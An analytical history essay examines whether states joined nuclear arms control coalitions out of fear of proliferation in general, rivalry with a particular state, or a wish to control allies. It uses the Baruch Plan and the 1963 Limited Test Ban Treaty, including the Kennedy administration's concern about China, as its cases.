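# Why States Join Nuclear Arms Control Coalitions: Fear of Spreading Weapons or Rivalry with a Particular State

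## What the question is and how it can be tested

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. This rule would hold back any newcomer to nuclear weapons that accepted it, and China was a likely newcomer. In a report that the New Zealand Press Association carried that July, China's state news agency accused Washington of exploiting the quarrel between Beijing and Moscow to keep China from becoming a nuclear power.

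An arms control coalition is a group of states that agree to limit a weapon or technology, either among themselves or in other states. Governments that form nuclear coalitions usually say they fear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Historians and political scientists have studied nuclear coalitions going back to 1946 and asked whether the governments feared the spread itself or wanted to stop or weaken one particular state. The same question now applies to the coalitions that governments are forming around advanced AI. The motive matters because it affects what a coalition does later. Governments that fear the spread have a reason to apply the rule to their own friends and to keep it after the original opponent has gone, while governments concerned with only one opponent have neither reason.

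### Three motives

A government has a general-spread motive when it wants a limit because it believes more holders of the weapon, whoever they are, would be dangerous. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, made that case at the United Nations from 1958. According to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), Aiken could think of no state that could acquire nuclear weapons without disturbing the existing uneasy peace. He argued that a small nuclear state might start a war between large ones by accident or mischief, and that its neighbors might attack it first because a sudden bomb next door was like a gun pushed through the window.

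Part of this fear is domino fear, the belief that one state's acquisition of nuclear weapons makes acquisition by others much more likely. Rivalry is the familiar mechanism, but Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, adds several more, including prestige, technical help from the new nuclear state, and the demonstration that a country of modest means can acquire nuclear weapons.

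A state has a named-state motive when it wants a limit because the limit would stop, weaken or isolate one identifiable state, whether or not the text names that state. The most obvious target is an enemy. Miller treats an enemy's bomb as a pure loss for the United States, which could no longer use force freely against that country and would face a higher risk of nuclear war. But the target may also be a neutral state or the coalition leader's own ally.

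Allies need a separate category because a government may want limits on nuclear weapons to keep control over its allies. Under this ally-control motive, the government expects that allies with their own nuclear weapons would need its protection less and obey it less. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, explains that a nuclear-armed ally may escalate a conflict against its protector's wishes while the protector's troops in the region remain targets. The weapons can also outlast the friendship, as Moscow learned after helping China work toward a nuclear bomb.

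Leaders don't always worry about an ally getting nuclear weapons. Miller lists benefits, such as stronger deterrence of a common enemy and forces freed for use elsewhere, and President Eisenhower thought in the 1950s that European allies should have nuclear weapons. When a leader does block an ally, we therefore need to explain why these benefits weren't enough to prevent it.

The named-state and ally-control motives overlap when a leader worries about one ally in particular, as some American officials did about West Germany. The motive is named-state if the leader fears what that country would do with the bomb, and ally-control if the leader fears how it would behave once it no longer needed protection.

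### Who had the bomb, and what the treaty requires

The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in October 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since built their own. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states as of January 2026.

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and power reactors produce plutonium as they run, so a civilian program can bring a country much closer to a weapon. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting used to check whether a government is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The government declares its material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency's inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Inspectors cannot physically stop diversion, but they make it more likely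 that other governments will learn of it in time to act.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text is published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The five states above meet that definition, and all other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty dates from 1968, took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

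The nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. They promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Like all other members, they must also negotiate in good faith toward disarmament and an early end to the arms race, but there is no fixed deadline.

Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept these safeguards. Any member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

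### Telling the motives apart

Governments rarely announce that they are targeting a particular state or trying to control an ally, so the evidence has to come from what officials wrote in private and what they did. The table shows what seven kinds of evidence should look like if a government had only one motive.

| Evidence | General-spread motive | Named-state motive | Ally-control motive |
|---|---|---|---|
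| Private records against public speeches | Officials voice the same fear in both, about many countries | Officials talk of spread in public and of one country in private | Officials talk of spread in public and of lost influence in private |
| The event just before the policy changed | A sign that many more states may soon arm | Progress toward the bomb by one state, or a break with it | Defiance by an ally that has just acquired the bomb |
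| Whom the rule binds | Every state without the weapon | One state, or a general rule that only one state feels | Allies above all |
| Who escapes it | No newcomer, friend or enemy | Anyone who is not the target | States whose obedience the leader never had |
| What the leaders gave up | Things they valued, including plans with their own friends | Only as much as stopping one state is worth | Troops and guarantees that keep allies dependent |
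| Whom the leaders enforce it against | Friends and enemies alike | The target, while others get away with violations | Dependent allies first |
| What happens after the rivalry ends | The effort continues | The effort fades | The effort lasts as long as the alliance |

Few real cases fit only one column. On January 21, 1965, President Lyndon Johnson received a secret report from the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, an advisory panel chaired by Roswell Gilpatric. In public that day, Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*, spoke only of the problems that "the spread of nuclear weapons" posed. The secret report, which Miller quotes at length, warned that India and Japan might be close to a decision, that Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and that Germany could then hardly be expected to hold back. It also warned that American influence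 would wane. The report named countries that the public statement did not, but it described a chain of countries rather than a single target, and its warning about influence belongs in the ally-control column.

Secrecy does not prove a hidden motive either. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, ruled out public discussion for the time being because Secretary of State Dean Rusk doubted the recommendations. Time's *Nuclear Proliferation* gave another reason that year, which was that the committee had reportedly warned that close cooperation with Moscow would weaken the Western alliance. Other private records do point to one country, China. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) describes senior officials under President Kennedy who were interested in acting against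 China's program, even in arranging with Moscow for an "accidental" bombing.

Timing can mislead too. China's test came shortly before Washington began to favor a treaty for all states, and Miller relies on that sequence to argue that slow-moving concerns, such as influence over allies, cannot explain such a sudden change. But the test is consistent with every explanation, because China was an American enemy, a former Soviet ally that had broken with Moscow, and a poor country whose success suggested that many others could do the same. In an *H-Diplo* review forum introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objected that Soviet nuclear forces were catching up with American ones in the same years, and he gave that more weight than China's test.

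The breadth of a rule is evidence of a government's motives because a rule that covers allies has drawbacks. A leader gives up some gains from an ally's bomb, and the ally resents any attempt to prevent it. On Miller's reasoning, a government should therefore decide case by case if it sees little risk that one state's bomb will lead others to build their own, and should want a rule for everyone only when it thinks one exception will lead to others. However, equal terms can also hide an aim of stopping particular states. Dane Swango, whose dissertation Miller discusses, saw the NPT's equality as a façade for stopping West Germany and India. Drafters may also leave names out because naming a state can block agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that members voiced general support for the treaty at its 2026 review conference but could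 not agree on a final document, in large part because of one sentence about Iran.

Exemptions are harder to disguise. States motivated by rivalry with a particular state should practice selective proliferation, which means opposing some states' nuclear weapons while accepting or helping others'. The NPT's cut-off date exempted China, which was on bad terms with both superpowers. This is only weak evidence that friendship did not decide who kept the bomb, because no treaty was going to take the bomb away from China.

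A better test may come if Washington has to decide whether to accept nuclear weapons in friendly states. Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly states where people now debate a nuclear option, and some officials and analysts in Washington see merit in the idea. He sides with William Foster, who rejected it in 1965 as head of the American arms control agency, arguing that Washington could not control who came next or stay out of a war in which nuclear weapons mattered. If an American government made exceptions for its friends while still opposing Iran's program, it would be replacing Foster's general opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons with selective opposition.

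A concession shows how much leaders wanted the rule only if they valued what they gave up. Before concluding the NPT, Washington dropped the Multilateral Force (MLF), its plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would share. This was a major sacrifice to officials who thought the fleet would hold the alliance together, but no sacrifice to anyone whose aim was to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons. The promise to negotiate disarmament also demanded little of the superpowers, neither of which ever delivered on it, according to Verdier (2008) in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*.

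On enforcement, Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States tried for seven decades to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to friends and enemies alike. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the H-Diplo forum, suspected that Washington was softer on allies it valued. In the same forum, Hal Brands quoted Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, as saying that the United States still objected to Pakistan's program but would set the matter aside "for the time being". Such leniency may mean that a leader never objected to a friendly state's bomb or, as Brown's words suggest, that something else mattered more at the time. Pressure on allies is also ambiguous, because a protector can threaten to withdraw troops or reactor fuel from an ally but has no such leverage over an enemy.

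Gavin pointed out in War on the Rocks that American alliances and security guarantees often deepened after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the country they were meant to contain. This suggests that their purpose was not purely anti-Soviet. But institutions can also persist through inertia, and a coalition's members can turn to a new rival.

### Mixed motives, tailored arguments and missing cases

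The table assumes one motive at a time, but governments often had several. In June 1966 Johnson urged action because India might decide to build the bomb. His reason, in the record that Miller quotes, was that others would undoubtedly follow. The worry about India drew much of its force from this domino fear, which would have had no immediate object without India. In a case like this, asking which motive the policy could have done without is more useful than asking which one was real.

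Officials also choose their arguments to suit the listener. In September 1966 Rusk told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that he was thinking less of West Germany than of countries such as Japan, India and Israel. If Nuti is right that Germany was Moscow's main concern all along, Rusk had good reason to play it down to Gromyko, whatever he believed. Officials' silence is also hard to interpret. When Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised China's program in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would not say that it worried him, according to Unredacted. He may not have been worried, or he may not have wanted to tell an American that he feared another communist state. Memoranda between colleagues are usually better evidence than talks between governments, though colleagues are trying to persuade each other too.

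Coalitions that never formed are easy to overlook. Aiken first put a resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons before a committee of the UN General Assembly in October 1958. In an early vote, 37 states supported it and 44 abstained, including the United States and Britain. NuclearPolicy101 recounts that he withdrew it two weeks after introducing it, once it was clear that no NATO government was ready to endorse it. Arguments much like Aiken's had therefore been available for a decade before the treaty of 1968, and something else had to change first, whether the leaders' fear that one state's nuclear weapons would lead others to acquire them, their relations with each other or the particular states they had in mind. A scholar who begins with the finished treaty will find those arguments in the speeches and may conclude that they produced it.

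### Leaders and followers

All these tests concern the states that lead a coalition. The states that follow respond to an offer the leaders have already made, so the number of members is poor evidence of what the leaders wanted. Verdier divides the other states into those for which the NPT's terms were enough, those that also needed a bribe or a threat from a superpower, and those that stayed out.

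Even states that joined willingly did so for different reasons. In 1963, Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Sweden's motive for accepting a rule that applied to all states was therefore concern about one particular state. According to Verdier, Mexico and Senegal ratified quickly because membership gave them access to American fuel for research reactors and other peaceful uses, and they would probably have renounced nuclear weapons for a smaller benefit.

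States also refused to sign for local reasons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes how Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, rejected the treaty with China and Pakistan in mind. Pakistan then would not sign without India, and Argentina and Chile would not sign without Brazil.

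## The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first attempt to build a nuclear arms control coalition came in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The United States offered to place all dangerous atomic work, including its own, under an international authority and eventually to give up its weapons. The Soviet Union refused, and historians still disagree about whether the offer was sincere. It is hard to tell which fear motivated the plan's supporters because the Soviet Union was the only likely rival in an arms race, so an official who feared a race in general and one who feared the Soviet Union in particular could support the same plan.

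### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to Baruch's speech

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 as the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee turned to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. One of the five, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the drafting.

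The consultants feared that atomic weapons would spread to many countries. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued that there was no adequate defense against these weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and other governments had every incentive to pursue them. The consultants wanted a plan in place before the arms race, which had already begun, became impossible to stop. They were also concerned for American interests, and warned that once many countries had the bomb, a country reluctant to strike first would be at a disadvantage.

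They did not think inspectors could police national atomic programs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, they proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Governments could still do research and generate power with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed would be hard to turn into explosives. Ownership would make cheating easier to spot, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's hands would be a violation in itself. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. (Some scholars have revived this idea for AI, as Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports.)

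President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on changes, the largest of which was to add enforcement. The consultants had left it out because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*. In his speech to the Commission on June 14, 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also said that none of the five great powers should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator.

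Several people in Washington thought this was a mistake. In *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (1946), Doyle told Acheson that it was unwise to raise enforcement so early. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that the veto hardly mattered because the other members could go to war against a violator without a UN vote, and Acheson made a similar point. If they were right, Baruch had provoked a dispute with Moscow over a provision that would have added little to anyone's security.

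### Control first, disarmament last

The order of the steps mattered more. Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, outlined a sequence in the letter that accompanied the consultants' work, and Baruch's speech followed much the same course:

1. While governments negotiate, the United States discloses only what they need to understand the proposal.
2. Once the Authority exists, it surveys the world's uranium and thorium and begins to take control of them. It receives most of the remaining science, but not the industrial know-how or the design of the bomb.
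3. The Authority takes over the plants that produce bomb material, and the United States hands over the know-how to run them.
4. When the whole system is working, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

Acheson's committee set no date for the end of American bomb production. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, privately estimated that the stages would take at least five years.

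This order was partly a response to domestic politics. In December 1945 Byrnes had taken a looser plan to Moscow that allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Truman was unhappy that Byrnes had omitted key passages on stages, and Byrnes had to restore them. Leading senators also insisted on a step-by-step process.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the result as a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could withdraw partway through with its bombs intact, while the Soviet Union could not take back what it had already revealed. Wallace raised this objection with Truman in July. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The Americans, he said, were asking it to give up both before they decided whether to continue.

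Soviet officials also saw the survey as a military threat. A map of Soviet mines and atomic facilities would show an attacker what to bomb, and several American generals and commentators favored a preventive attack during the American nuclear monopoly. Soviet officials did not expect the Authority to be neutral either, since the United States and its friends dominated the UN. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought the United States would probably control any such body in practice. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

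The early stages were risky for Washington too. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. Openness could also have revealed how weak the American arsenal was. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that it held about seven bombs in January 1946, when a military planning committee was assuming 196.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

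Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all they had within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organize the exchange of atomic information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council, where Moscow would keep its veto. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy, and it would have had to do so before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. The next day Truman told reporters that he endorsed every provision of Baruch's plan.

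Soviet leaders later softened their public position on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes their private cables. In October Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. Later that month Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. But in November he proposed that Moscow call for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed within two days.

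Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and he also wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly. Proposing a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan could help him do that whether or not anyone accepted it. Holloway does not conclude that Stalin wanted a deal.

In December Baruch submitted his recommendations for the Commission's report. According to a news account of the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, they still barred any veto that would protect a willful violator. They also left the Commission to decide when each stage was complete. Ten of its twelve members voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions could not block the report, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In *Letter Accepting Resignation*, Truman told Baruch that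 the vote was a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. The same vote gave Moscow reason to worry, because the body that had just backed the American plan ten to nothing would also decide when the United States had to disarm.

The Security Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks ended in November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*), by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

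### A sincere offer or a protected monopoly

Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary and treats it as an effort to prevent a permanent state of nuclear terror. Clement Zablocki, the congressman who introduced Wu's study, also called it an early and serious attempt at control. The best evidence for this view is the consultants' report. Zaidi and Dafoe judge from the historical literature that the consultants believed their plan could work.

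Other historians focus on Baruch and the officials around him. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. They also cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who found that some American policymakers expected to blame Moscow if the talks failed. Officials saw value in the monopoly, and Time reported in May 1946 that they regarded the bomb as one restraint on Soviet power.

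The most revealing document is the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), which records a private meeting between Baruch's delegation and senior officers on August 22. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had never firmly promised to destroy its bombs. It had said only that it would dispose of them under the terms of a treaty, although the public seemed to think otherwise. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the UN. He also suggested that a committee of the great powers' officers certify that each stage was complete, which would have let the United States veto the move to the next one. Moscow would have had the same veto, but the suggestion still fits badly with Baruch's public campaign against vetoes.

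John Hancock, a member of the delegation, said it did not intend to compromise on the plan's basic principles. Groves wanted the talks to be patient and visibly fair whether or not the Russians would accept. If they refused, he said, Washington could count on the world's support for whatever it then had to do.

This is strong evidence that some officials were preparing to blame Moscow, but it does not establish what they wanted, because a negotiator who hopes for agreement also wants to look reasonable if the talks fail. The delegation itself had not settled what it wanted. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's colleagues, opposed even thinking about a fallback plan, because people might conclude that Washington had deliberately made an unacceptable offer and really wanted "an atomic alliance against Russia". He insisted that any plan include all nations, and he told the officers that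 a world without atomic bombs would fit the UN's aims better than an American stockpile.

Washington's concessions count against the idea that it simply wanted to keep its monopoly, unless it was sure the plan would never reach the stage where it had to make them. If the plan had been fully carried out, the United States would have given an international authority its atomic plants and the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Some of the authority's plants would probably have been on Soviet soil, since Turner expected the large ones to go to the five great powers. Baruch warned that a government that seized such a plant might have a bomb within a year.

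Washington's refusal to make certain concessions counts against the view that it mainly feared an arms race. Officials with that fear had a reason to make the first stages safer for Moscow, for example by pausing bomb production during the survey. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one, and no agreement would leave the United States with the only bombs. Groves was also trying to corner the world's uranium to delay or stop the Soviet program, and in December 1945 he claimed that a secret trust controlled 97 percent of the world's output. That effort was motivated by rivalry with a particular state, and it continued while Baruch was offering to put all uranium under international control.

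The consultants and the negotiators differed largely because they had different expectations of how long the monopoly would last. Many scientists thought the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, which made the monopoly worth trading while it still had value. Groves usually said twenty years, and Truman believed in early 1946 that the monopoly would be long. A leader who accepted that estimate had little reason to take risks for an agreement. Relations with Moscow were also getting worse, with the exposure of a Soviet spy ring early in the year and disputes over Iran and Turkey. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda.

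The evidence supports both explanations. A general fear of an arms race produced the plan for international control, while distrust of the Soviet Union increasingly determined how much Washington would risk to get it. Baruch did not create the plan's imbalance, however, because the consultants' earlier proposal had already left the United States free to keep making bombs at the start.

### Could Moscow have accepted?

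A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) predicted in April, before Baruch announced his changes, that Moscow would resist any supervision and wait until it had its own bomb. Oppenheimer was hardly more optimistic. Hancock, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded him saying that month that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet one. He still favored making an honorable proposal to test whether Moscow would cooperate. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

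Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. One would have been a problem for any version of the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to dangers that Stalin would not accept. They caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

The plan's terms applied to every state. Britain voted in favor even though it would have had to give up the bomb project it had restarted. As an American ally, it had little reason to fear that inspectors were choosing targets for an American attack. The Soviet Union had to consider that possibility from the first survey onward, years before the United States would have to give up any bombs. A proposal for universal control can fail in this way even if its authors are sincere, because the state it would bind first believes the proposal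 is aimed at it.

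## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Disputes over inspection helped defeat the Baruch Plan and later delayed a ban on nuclear tests for years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the pause lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, and doubts about verification hampered the talks. American scientists said they could not reliably identify underground explosions without inspections. Moscow had once offered two or three inspections, but Khrushchev withdrew the offer on July 15, 1963. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev did so because he distrusted Western promises not to spy, which he compared to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone.

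The negotiators got around the problem by leaving out underground tests. The treaty, which they initialed ten days later, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its members also promise not to help anyone else carry out such explosions. They may test underground if the radioactive debris stays within their borders, and they may withdraw on much the same terms as members of the later NPT.

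These terms were harder on a newcomer than on an established nuclear state. The United States and the Soviet Union had already exploded hundreds of devices, mostly in the open air, and could keep improving their designs underground. A newcomer would have to learn how to contain and measure an underground explosion before it knew whether its first bomb worked. American officials believed that no country could acquire nuclear weapons without testing in the atmosphere, and Harriman told Khrushchev so. The claim was too strong, since India signed the treaty and carried out its first test underground in 1974.

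This imbalance does not show that the negotiators designed the treaty to hold newcomers back, because the American and British governments said they preferred a ban on all tests. Such a ban would have closed the underground route to newcomers, but it would also have stopped the two governments' own testing. To learn whether American officials were thinking of newcomers in general or of China, we have to look at what they said and did.

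### Kennedy's forecasts and his worry about China

At a news conference on March 21, 1963, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) recounts that he raised the figure to as many as 25 later in the same session. The Medford Mail Tribune (1963) interpreted the speech as a sign of inner turmoil and reported that Kennedy feared leaving a greater nuclear danger to a future president.

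In private, Kennedy had been talking about China. On January 10, Bundy told John McCone, the director of central intelligence, that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear program were the two issues foremost in Kennedy's mind. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports this exchange from newly declassified documents. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable", and Bundy said the United States should be ready to act unless the Chinese agreed to stop.

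Twelve days later Kennedy spoke to the National Security Council. Three accounts of that talk tie the test ban to China, but only one makes China the main reason for it. In that account, quoted by Burr and Richelson, he said that the "primary purpose" of the test ban negotiations was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. In the State Department's *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy, January 22* (1963), he thought a ban might produce pressure against a Chinese bomb, and he wanted to hold China back because it seemed likely to be America's major antagonist from the late 1960s on. The most tentative account is by General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Taylor wrote in *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by Gen. Taylor, January 22* that Kennedy hoped a ban might restrain China and thought it might be worthwhile if it could. Taylor added that the ban would end if China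 started testing.

American officials worried about a Chinese bomb partly because of how other countries might respond. Early in 1961 CIA analysts expected that a Chinese or Israeli bomb might lead rivals to build their own. That September George McGhee, who ran the State Department's planning staff, suggested encouraging India, and perhaps helping it, to test a bomb before China did, so that a Chinese test would impress Asia less. The idea was reasonable if China was the only concern, but Rusk vetoed even a diluted version because helping one country would "start us down a jungle path from which I see no exit". He objected even though India was friendly and its bomb was meant to counter an enemy. Few statements in the private record show the fear of general spread as clearly.

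### Harriman's mission to Moscow

Kennedy had the idea of working with Moscow against China as early as June 1961, when he raised the problem of a nuclear China with Khrushchev in Vienna and got no response. In January 1963 Harriman proposed a bargain. He argued that the Soviet Union feared a nuclear West Germany, as he did himself, and the United States feared a nuclear China, so the two could reach an understanding about both. Together, he wrote to Kennedy, they could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". In May Bundy suggested a private exchange on China to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, but Dobrynin complained about the MLF instead.

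Kennedy's instructions reached Harriman in Moscow in mid-July. Harriman was to tell Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force could be dangerous to everyone, and to find out how Khrushchev felt about limiting or preventing it. Kennedy also wanted to know whether Khrushchev would act himself or accept American action.

Khrushchev avoided discussing China. When Harriman raised the subject at their first meeting, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing, if he could get a visa. Pressed again, Khrushchev said that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and that only the United States and the Soviet Union could afford to accumulate them. At a later meeting he predicted that the bomb would make China more restrained, since whoever lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He also refused to isolate China while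 France still rejected the treaty.

Khrushchev had domestic reasons for this caution. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson think he could not have discussed action against a fellow communist state without political damage. He probably also exaggerated his indifference, since Moscow had cut off its help to the Chinese program and never delivered the sample bomb it had promised.

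Harriman came to think that Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly for his quarrel with China. The July 18 cable *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records his view that Khrushchev would try to get as many countries as possible to sign, so that China would stand alone on an issue that stirred strong feelings in poorer countries. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join and that pressure from Africa in particular would then be very great. Harriman called the theory too nebulous to act on. Gromyko's wife gave it some support a few days later, when she said at a reception that Moscow needed the treaty so that it could call the Chinese to account when they exploded their first bomb. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that her remark reached the president.

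Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reached a similar view after the signing. In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963), he told Rusk that the treaty put some blame on Beijing for pursuing nuclear weapons but did not slow its program. He expected Moscow to go on isolating China and thought a Soviet attack unlikely unless China became a direct threat. So the Soviet leaders seem to have had their own motive directed at China in particular, though they wanted to use the treaty to embarrass China and had no interest in Kennedy's more forceful suggestions.

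### How serious was the talk of force?

In *JFK, China, and the Bomb* (1988), the historian Gordon Chang was the first to document the American discussions of force. Bundy replied in a book published the same year that the discussions had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson disagree, and have documents showing that officials did some planning.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long list of ways to force China to accept a test ban, including sabotage by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air strikes on nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, advised that open force was unrealistic because China might sign under pressure and then break its promise. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether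 air strikes escalated the conflict or quickly made China submit, but doubted Moscow would cooperate. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, nevertheless drafted a plan that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes.

Planning continued after Khrushchev's rebuff. On July 31, less than a week after Harriman initialed the treaty, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack instead. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, asked for American help with a commando raid. Kennedy wondered whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down. American analysts mistakenly believed that Baotou had a plutonium reactor. China made its first bomb with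 enriched uranium.

None of this proves that Kennedy intended to attack. Armed forces prepare many plans that no president adopts, and Kennedy told Chiang that he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that he had approved in 1961. Foster's recollection that Kennedy would "think out loud" about sending an anonymous airplane suggests that he was trying out an idea. Another historian, Lawrence Freedman, doubts that Kennedy had any particular action in mind when he wrote Harriman's instructions. Still, Kennedy had Harriman ask the Soviet Union to tolerate American action against China, and there is no sign that he made a similar request about any other country in his forecast.

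By then some of Kennedy's officials had begun to question the premise. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on McGhee's former staff, concluded in a 1963 study that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia. He expected China to use it mainly to deter attack and worried more about its psychological effect on China's neighbors. Kennedy probably never saw the study.

### West Germany and the treatment of friends

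In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg extends the argument that the treaty targeted particular states. He argues that Kennedy's policy was aimed at China and West Germany, and that Kennedy did not apply it evenly to other countries. In his account, the test ban mattered because it was part of an unwritten settlement of the Cold War in Europe, under which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and under American protection, American troops would stay there, and Moscow would stop threatening West Berlin. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. By signing the test ban, it also accepted a limit on its nuclear options in a treaty with Moscow.

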